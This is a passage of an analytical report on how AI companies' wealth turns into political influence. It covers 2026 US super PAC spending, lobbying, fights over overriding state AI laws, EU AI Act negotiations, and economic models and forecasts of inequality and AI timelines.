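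Public First's spending also converts wealth into political power, whatever one thinks of its aims. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would hold back smaller companies. The accusation fits poorly with the main bills, which put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic. But a large company can usually afford to comply more easily than a company trying to catch up with it.

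### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sold software to immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit because of that work.

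News reports give different totals for the race:

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, six days before the vote | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | About $21 million |
| The Guardian, after the vote | More than $8 million | More than $16 million | More than $24 million |
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3 million |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |

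The figures in the first row come from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) and are probably low because the groups were still spending. The Guardian's figures, taken here from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭狂擲數千萬美元介入美選 AI監管成戰場* (2026), include $3.5 million from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. Sledge counts only the two main networks. Adding the $3.5 million to Sledge's total gives $24.8 million, which matches the Guardian's. Public First's share would then be about $13 million, so Stan's $15 million may include some of Larsen's money. On any of these counts, Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

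He finished second to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman had endorsed. The Leading the Future network spent $8 million and kept its main target out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with much the same position on AI. Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take instructions from them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

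It may have gained more elsewhere. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI. A legislator in Ohio or Texas considering a safety bill would have heard of him, but would also have heard that a rival company's allies spent about $16 million on Bores's side. Fairshake's threat worked partly because no crypto company was paying to defend Sherrod Brown.

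### The November elections

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections. Most of it went to primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, evidently because it found few close races where spending it looked wise.

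In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's super PACs backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who later lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, partly because Democrats had a very good year and won both houses of Congress. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how voters felt about AI.

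The ballot measures are better evidence, because they put the question to voters directly. Voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures that November. Opponents presumably got measures onto the ballot mainly where they expected to win, so the average American town may be less hostile than these results suggest. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

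### Why a super PAC's win rate says little

Fairshake told reporters that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A super PAC that backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to pick sides in the other 18 races would have expected to win nine of those 18, and about 90% of races overall, even if its money had never changed a vote.

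Leading the Future's losses can mislead in the same way. Much of its money in the general election went to candidates in safe seats, who did not need help to win. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the aim may have been to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress". A handful of friendly members on the right committee can stop a bill, and members with safe seats often stay for decades. Their influence would not show up in election results, but it might show up years later if a clause is removed from a bill before anybody votes on it.

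The spending also seems to have changed what candidates said. Sledge noticed that general-election candidates tried to appear more supportive of AI safety than their opponents, and Bores thought the attacks on him had drawn attention to the issue. If so, part of Leading the Future's spending was counterproductive. The networks' donors were public during the campaigns, so candidates could make them a campaign issue. Voters in 1904, by contrast, did not learn about New York Life's gift until the following year.

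But disclosure was incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Lobbyists, appointments and contracts

AI companies' spending on lobbying grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $1.8 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. It has also set up super PACs for state elections, with about $65 million to spend.

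The companies won an important state fight in 2024, before any AI super PAC existed. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said it regulated models by their size instead of how people used them. Several members of Congress from his own party had also asked him to veto it, so lobbying was only one of the pressures on him. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

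Appointments probably mattered more than lobbying at the federal level. Musk, who owns xAI, gave more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans in 2024. By early 2025, he was running an effort to cut federal agencies and their staff. Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI policy. On his first day in office, Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

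Trump had promised in 2023 to cancel that order, before most of this money arrived. As with McKinley and the gold standard, donors helped elect a man who already agreed with them. Musk's influence was brief. He left the government in May 2025 and publicly fell out with Trump within days.

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government had obvious reasons to buy AI, and its choice of four rivals makes it less likely that political gifts decided the awards. But the contracts made the companies useful to the military, which is how Carvalho expects them to become partners of the state.

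### The fight to override state laws

What Leading the Future wants most is a federal law that stops states from making their own rules for AI developers. This is called preemption. Kolko thought the railroads of the 1880s wanted a federal law for much the same purpose. AI companies and their allies have tried several times to get preemption:

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
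| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November–December 2025 | A similar ban, possibly in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about developing AI models | Replaced by a narrower bill |
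| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill | Its Democratic sponsor is seeking to rewrite it |

The Leading the Future network launched a month after the heavy defeat in the Senate. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed too, Trump signed the executive order. It created a group of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome.

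The order had some effect without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since signing it, and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already under way.

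In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed making AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. The White House called his bill unfixable, and he withdrew it. He plans to bring it back in the next session.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after the order, states elsewhere were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

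The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unions and consumer groups objected, and other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group also said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

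Their second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of Fiefia's proposal. States could still regulate companies that use AI and pass laws to protect children.

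In November, after the elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum. If federal law gave companies fifteen days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow thirty. Companies would get national rules but would still have to follow stricter state laws, which many of them had wanted to avoid. Somebody would also have to decide which of two complicated laws is stricter.

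At the start of December, Congress had not passed any preemption law. Democrats will control both houses from January, so Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue, perhaps alongside a federal standard. At a conference on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group still argued for one national standard, warning that conflicting state rules would hurt small companies most. Fiefia responded to the idea of a temporary freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

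### What the government can do to the companies

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label previously reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban.

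On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though Brockman is a major Trump donor. An analysis in *Lawfare* that October called the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order that month had said it was not creating one.

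In these cases, money and friends in government gave AI companies little protection once officials decided that a model was a security matter. No nineteenth-century president could have taken Standard Oil's best product off the market in a day. But the power to do this to an AI model gives every AI company a new reason to please officials. A company that needs an official's goodwill before each release may spend more on politics, and the official can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety.

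### Mistral and the European Union

The AI company Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, gained influence before it had much money. Its advisers and early shareholders included Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until 2022. In September 2023, he joined a government committee on AI. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the general-purpose models that Mistral builds. Mistral and O argued that such rules could destroy European AI companies.

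In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead. The deal of December 2023 gave them part of what they wanted. It kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which few if any European models had used at the time. It also excused many openly released models from some of the paperwork. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as an independent European rival to the large American companies.

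The deal came only about eight months after Mistral was founded. France wanted its own AI industry and might have fought the rules without O's help, and larger American companies were also lobbying against them. Even so, a start-up helped by a former minister and a government that feared falling behind did about as well as Leading the Future has with $100 million.

### How fast it happened, and what got in the way

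| Case | Fortune | First documented favour | First effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto companies | About 2017–21 | 2025 | None yet |
| American AI companies | From about 2023 | 2024 on a veto, 2025 from the White House | None yet |
| Mistral | Still small in 2023 | 2023 | None yet |

AI companies gained political favours within about two years of the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Standard Oil took longer, even if we accept the weakest evidence of the favours it gained. The Pacific railroads were about as fast as the AI companies, and they too dealt with a government that badly wanted what they were building.

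The favours came mostly from presidents and governors, who can sign an executive order or veto a bill on their own. But the next person in office can reverse the order, and a legislature can pass a new bill. The companies have had much less success with Congress, partly because they need it to act, and as Hovenkamp points out, laws are easier to block than to pass. If Congress does nothing, the states keep regulating.

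Congress didn't act for several reasons, and AI money on the other side was probably not the most important. The Senate voted 99 to 1 before Public First existed. Many Republicans wanted to protect their own states' laws, especially on children's safety, and by 2026 many voters had come to dislike the industry. After the elections, technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion within days, and Smith thinks investors were partly reacting to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. This is very rough evidence of the elections' effect, because investors were also worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres.

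Local hostility to data centres could check AI companies for longer than most forms of leverage, because it does not depend on anyone's job. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, and the people who live nearby can try to refuse all of them. A company that is refused can try the next town, as the Southern Pacific did when San Bernardino would not pay. It can also make local permits its next lobbying issue by asking a state or federal government to overrule the towns.

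## Models and forecasts of how fast AI wealth could become power

Case histories can show how long a reform took, but not how it would have fared against people with ten times as much to lose. Economists study such questions with formal models, in which they describe a few groups with simple aims and work out what each would do. The answers depend on the assumptions, but readers can see what those are.

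### When a reform makes the rich spend more

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) tries to explain why a country can change its constitution without changing who gets what. One example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained freedom and the vote, but landowners kept their plantations and cheap labour, partly through violence and rules that made it hard for workers to leave.

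In the model, a small elite competes with many more citizens. Whichever side has more power in a given year sets the economic rules and decides whether the country will be a democracy the next year. The elite buys informal power with money, but no citizen spends money on politics because each has too little to gain. Citizens get some power from organising, with more success in some years than others, and democracy gives them a fixed amount of formal power.

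When citizens gain the vote, each member of the elite responds by spending more:

extra spending per member = citizens' added power ÷ (power bought per dollar × number of members)

Suppose a democratic reform gives citizens 1,000 units of power, a dollar buys 2 units, and the elite has 100 members. Each member spends $5 more, so together they buy another 1,000 units, and the elite wins exactly as often as before the reform.

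The reform fails completely because each member keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of extra chance of winning. Democracy does not change the price of power or the value of winning, so the elite stops at the same chance of winning as before. This requires several assumptions:

- A dollar buys the elite as much power in a democracy as it did before.
- Democracy adds a fixed amount to citizens' power.
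- Each extra dollar is as easy for the elite to give up as the last.
- The elite is small and gains so much from winning that spending always pays.

For the elite to offset the reform fully, a technical condition on how citizens' luck in organising varies must also hold. If a dollar buys less power in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the reform's effect. The evidence on American election laws fits a partial offset better. Companies partly evaded state bans on election spending, but laws still shifted in their favour after *Citizens United* ended the bans.

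A modest reform can backfire in this model, because a stronger democracy gives the elite more reason to spend money on avoiding it. But if the citizens' advantage is large enough, the elite gives up and democracy becomes permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore suggest combining a new right to vote with other changes, such as making it harder for the elite to capture political parties or reducing what it gains by winning.

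The elite's wealth does not appear in the formula. In the model, members of the elite spend according to what they stand to gain, so a company that expects to make a fortune from AI might spend heavily before it has made one. The model also implies that a smaller elite spends more per member. But it treats the elite as a single group with one goal, and Leading the Future and Public First have different goals.

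### Does competition end in oligarchy?

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models any number of groups competing for a prize, such as public money or favourable laws, rather than dividing society into an elite and citizens. Power fades unless a group keeps investing in it, and building it quickly takes disproportionately more resources. A group's chance of winning depends on how much more power it has than the others.

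Two closely matched groups keep investing because each would lose too much by falling behind. If one group starts far ahead, the others give up. With N equal groups, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two groups and about 1/100 for a hundred. Equality therefore lasts while there are few powerful groups, but eventually breaks down as their number grows.

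Suppose the benefit of the last unit of power is that fraction times 4, where 4 measures how strongly power affects who wins, and that maintaining this unit costs 0.3. The benefit is 1 with two groups and 0.36 with ten, so in both cases every group keeps investing. With thirteen groups it is about 0.28, which is less than the cost, and equality breaks down. One dictator or a few oligarchs can still hold on to power, because they face few serious rivals. Papazyan concludes that today's concentration of power will not correct itself in large societies if nobody intervenes from outside the contest.

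Several things could prevent this result:

- **A bigger prize.** With a hundred groups in the example above, equality would survive if the prize were about 7.6 times as large and power cost no more to maintain.
- **Coalitions.** A hundred groups might combine into a few well-matched parties or unions. Papazyan leaves this to later research.
- **Patience.** If the groups care enough about the distant future, equality becomes the only stable outcome. Papazyan treats this as a technical exception, but it could matter a lot, since parties and unions often plan for decades.
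- **Outside intervention.** This is difficult, because whoever intervenes becomes a competitor for power, as Putin's government did when it took on the oligarchs.

The equations also allow an outcome that Papazyan says little about, in which nobody has any power and nobody finds it worth building. This equality gets easier to sustain as the number of groups grows, but a country that already has billionaires would not start from it.

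The richest Americans' share of wealth fell sharply between 1929 and 1950, in a country of well over 100 million people. This fits the model only if the crash, the war and the New Deal count as outside interventions. Large societies have had such interventions quite often, so the result is more useful as a warning about what happens without them than as a prediction. Neither model can be used to estimate how many years this takes, because neither uses data on how quickly real groups gain power.

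### The race between growth and reform

Lags matter more when fortunes grow quickly, because a fortune that grows at a yearly rate g multiplies by (1 + g)^L over a lag of L years. Standard Oil dominated its industry by about 1880, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. At an assumed 5% a year, a fortune would grow to about 4.5 times its original size over those 31 years. A fortune that doubles every year would grow that much in about 2.2 years.

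| Growth per year | Time to grow 4.5 times | Growth over 19 years, the lag for railroad rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 years | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 8.3 years | 32 times |
| 50% | 3.7 years | About 2,200 times |
| 100% | 2.2 years | About 524,000 times |

At the last figure, a billion dollars would become $524 trillion, more than four times what the whole world produces in a year. No fortune can double every year for nineteen years, so the calculation is only useful for short lags.

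The comparison also understates how fast Rockefeller's wealth grew, because starting in 1880 leaves out the decade when Standard Oil grew fastest, and stopping in 1911 leaves out the jump in his fortune after the break-up. However, the American economy roughly tripled in money terms between those years, so a fortune that grew 4.5 times gained only about 50% relative to the economy. By contrast, if a fortune grows that much in two years, nearly all of the growth is a gain relative to everyone else.

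Influence may also grow more slowly or more quickly than wealth. A formula in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) helps show how much this matters. In the paper's model, AI takes over all work at an uncertain date, and each household then controls a share of the AI labour proportional to its wealth raised to the power λ. If one household has twice the wealth of another, it gets twice as much AI labour when λ is 1, four times as much when λ is 2, and the same amount when λ is 0.

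The same formula can be applied to political influence. When a fortune grows 4.5 times, its owner's influence roughly doubles if λ is 0.5, but grows about twenty times if λ is 2. Maresca chose values for λ without estimating them, and no one has measured λ for politics. Ken Griffin spent $50 million in Illinois and lost, which suggests that λ is low, at least for advertising. It might be higher for buying a platform or choosing who holds office.

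Maresca's model predicts that if households expect wealth to determine who controls AI, they will compete to save more, and lenders will demand much higher interest. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. American rates have been far below that range, so most savers evidently don't expect such competition, though they could be wrong.

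### AI revenue, wages and the largest fortunes

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that annual pace, revenue would grow 4.5 times in about seven months. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and at the slower rate the same increase would take about a year.

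The company still had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, around thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Its owners' wealth depends on investors expecting large profits later, so it can shrink quickly. But a company can seek political influence while losing money, as the transcontinental railroads did.

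American workers' share of income is at a record low. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But most of the fall from about 58% in 1970 came before AI could have caused it. The other half also includes the earnings of self-employed people, some taxes, and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so not all of it goes to shareholders.

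The largest fortunes have grown faster than the economy over the past century. *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (Krugman, 2026) compares the five richest Americans in 1918 with the fifteen richest in 2025, because the population had more than tripled. The 2025 group owned a larger share of all wealth, and its fortunes were also larger relative to the size of the economy.

How Musk's fortune compares with Rockefeller's depends partly on the choice of year. *Forbes* put Rockefeller's fortune at $1.2 billion in 1918, about 1.6% of that year's national output, and Elon Musk's at $428 billion in 2025, about 1.4%. But wartime inflation had swollen the 1918 economy, and Rockefeller's $900 million in 1913 was more than 2% of output. By 2025 no American had passed Rockefeller at his peak, but many more people were close to that level. Krugman notes that his figures predate the stock-market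 listing of Musk's company SpaceX.

### Will AI concentrate wealth?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

The argument depends on whether machines need workers. When they do, each additional machine is less useful, just as a third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands. So when rich people invested in more equipment in the past, each piece earned less, while workers became more valuable and wages rose. This limited how much inequality could grow from saving alone. Robots that need no workers would remove that limit because they would stay useful however many there were. Nearly all income would then go to their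 owners.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They think the coefficient for income might settle around 0.95 if income came only from investments and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

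They expect it to keep rising after that, because rich people can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary families often have much of their wealth in a house, which isn't used to build or run AI.

Their main remedy is a steeply progressive global tax on capital. Such a tax would be very hard to pass, since countries could compete for capital as New Jersey and Delaware competed for company charters.

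Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the prediction and the remedy, and says the separate parts of the argument are easy to lose track of. One part is how fast equipment wears out. If a robot earns $100 a year but its owner must spend $60 of that replacing worn-out parts, the owner can live on or reinvest only $40. Another is who really pays a tax, since owners may pass some of it on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people on all sides of such debates rely on unstated assumptions, some of them false.

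Much depends on whether AI can do all work or only most of it. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important goods and services still needed people, workers' share of income could rise. If machines made everything except nursing care almost free, people would spend much of their money on nurses, and nurses would be well paid. An economy with 95% of its work automated might therefore be much more equal than one with 100%. A Forethought interview, *will automation cause runaway inequality*, discusses how to measure whether machines are becoming able to reproduce themselves without workers. One sign would be accelerating economic growth, which the richest countries have not had for centuries.

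A separate dispute is whether the AI companies themselves are in a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could, usually because starting up is expensive and each additional sale costs little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought the market for the most capable AI models would tend toward natural monopoly.

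Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that training the world's best model is extremely expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. Each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last, while better methods keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched one of OpenAI's models this way. In late 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind the leading models.

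Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base will protect a leading AI company as it protected Facebook. AI companies used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing. Now they rely more on virtual environments in which a model practises hard problems and gets feedback on its answers, and a company can build these without a large user base. Vipra and Korinek wrote before this change and before DeepSeek's success. But Goldstein and Salib cover only the models, not chips and cloud computing, where a few companies may keep much more market power.

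Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but tiny profit margins. The companies reduce overall wealth inequality but remain immensely powerful. A company with a 2% margin on $5 trillion of sales would still make $100 billion a year, more than 1,200 times what AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in 2026. It could also have leverage over customers who could not easily do without it.

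AI could make the owners of capital very rich as a group even if no AI company has a monopoly. The money might go to people who own chip factories, power stations or the businesses that use cheap AI. These owners would outnumber the large AI companies and would disagree about many laws, but they would probably agree in opposing a tax on capital.

### When AI could do most work

Forecasts of when AI could do most work differ by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development a great deal. The project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

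In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

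The institute's milestone sounds somewhat easier to reach, so the different milestones do not explain the gap. Timing may explain some of it. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before that autumn's run of AI results in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project had just moved its dates much closer. The project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, which is useful evidence about AI research but weaker evidence about law or medicine.

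Most people wouldn't lose their jobs as soon as either milestone was reached, because companies take time to adopt new technology, some laws require a human to do the work, and manual jobs need capable robots. Wealth can start turning into political power long before those job losses, and it already has.

The forecasts leave very different amounts of time for a political response. Americans will have ten regular national elections before AI outperforms top experts if that takes until 2047, but none if it happens before 2028. The later date would also give even a reform as slow as railroad regulation time to work.

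Lags may also matter more when technology changes quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while many institutions keep to fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, for instance, the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider a vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce the meeting at least fifteen days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, a two-year Congress would have to deal with twenty years' worth of change at today's pace.

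### A simulation that gives a closing date

In one online simulation that combines growth, lags and lobbying, the time for effective action runs out in about 2027. AI companies gain economic power as their systems replace workers. The public takes a year and a half to recognise the problem, and governments take another two and a half years to pass laws. Lobbying weakens those laws, so their effect is their strength multiplied by the share that companies have not captured. The crisis comes when AI companies hold 60% of economic power, which they reach in 2031 if AI replaces workers quickly.

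Subtracting the two delays, which total four years, from 2031 gives 2027, nearly the same closing date. In the simulation's slower scenarios, the crisis comes in 2038 or 2041, and the same subtraction gives 2034 or 2037. If governments took nineteen years to act, as Congress did to control railroad rates, the time for action would have run out in about 2010, before OpenAI was founded. The closing date therefore follows mostly from the author's assumptions about automation and political delay. The author also expects particular dates to be wrong by three to five years, which is longer than the time left before the deadline.

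The assumption about lobbying is weaker still. It is based on recent growth rates, including OpenAI's roughly sevenfold increase in lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024. If that growth had continued, OpenAI would be spending about $4.3 billion a year by 2028, close to what all federal lobbyists reported in 2024. But its spending less than doubled in 2025. More lobbying also doesn't reliably mean more capture, since AI companies were spending more than ever when the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws.

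The simulation also treats the leading AI companies as a fairly unified group, although they want different laws and answer to different governments. The 60% threshold is the author's own choice, and no historical evidence suggests that political reform stops working at that point.

The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies than for setting a deadline. One remedy proposed alongside it is to give regulators permanent authority to act, so they don't have to wait for a new law each time. If that cut the political delay from two and a half years to one and a half, people would have an extra year. Governments can act quickly when they have such authority, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026.
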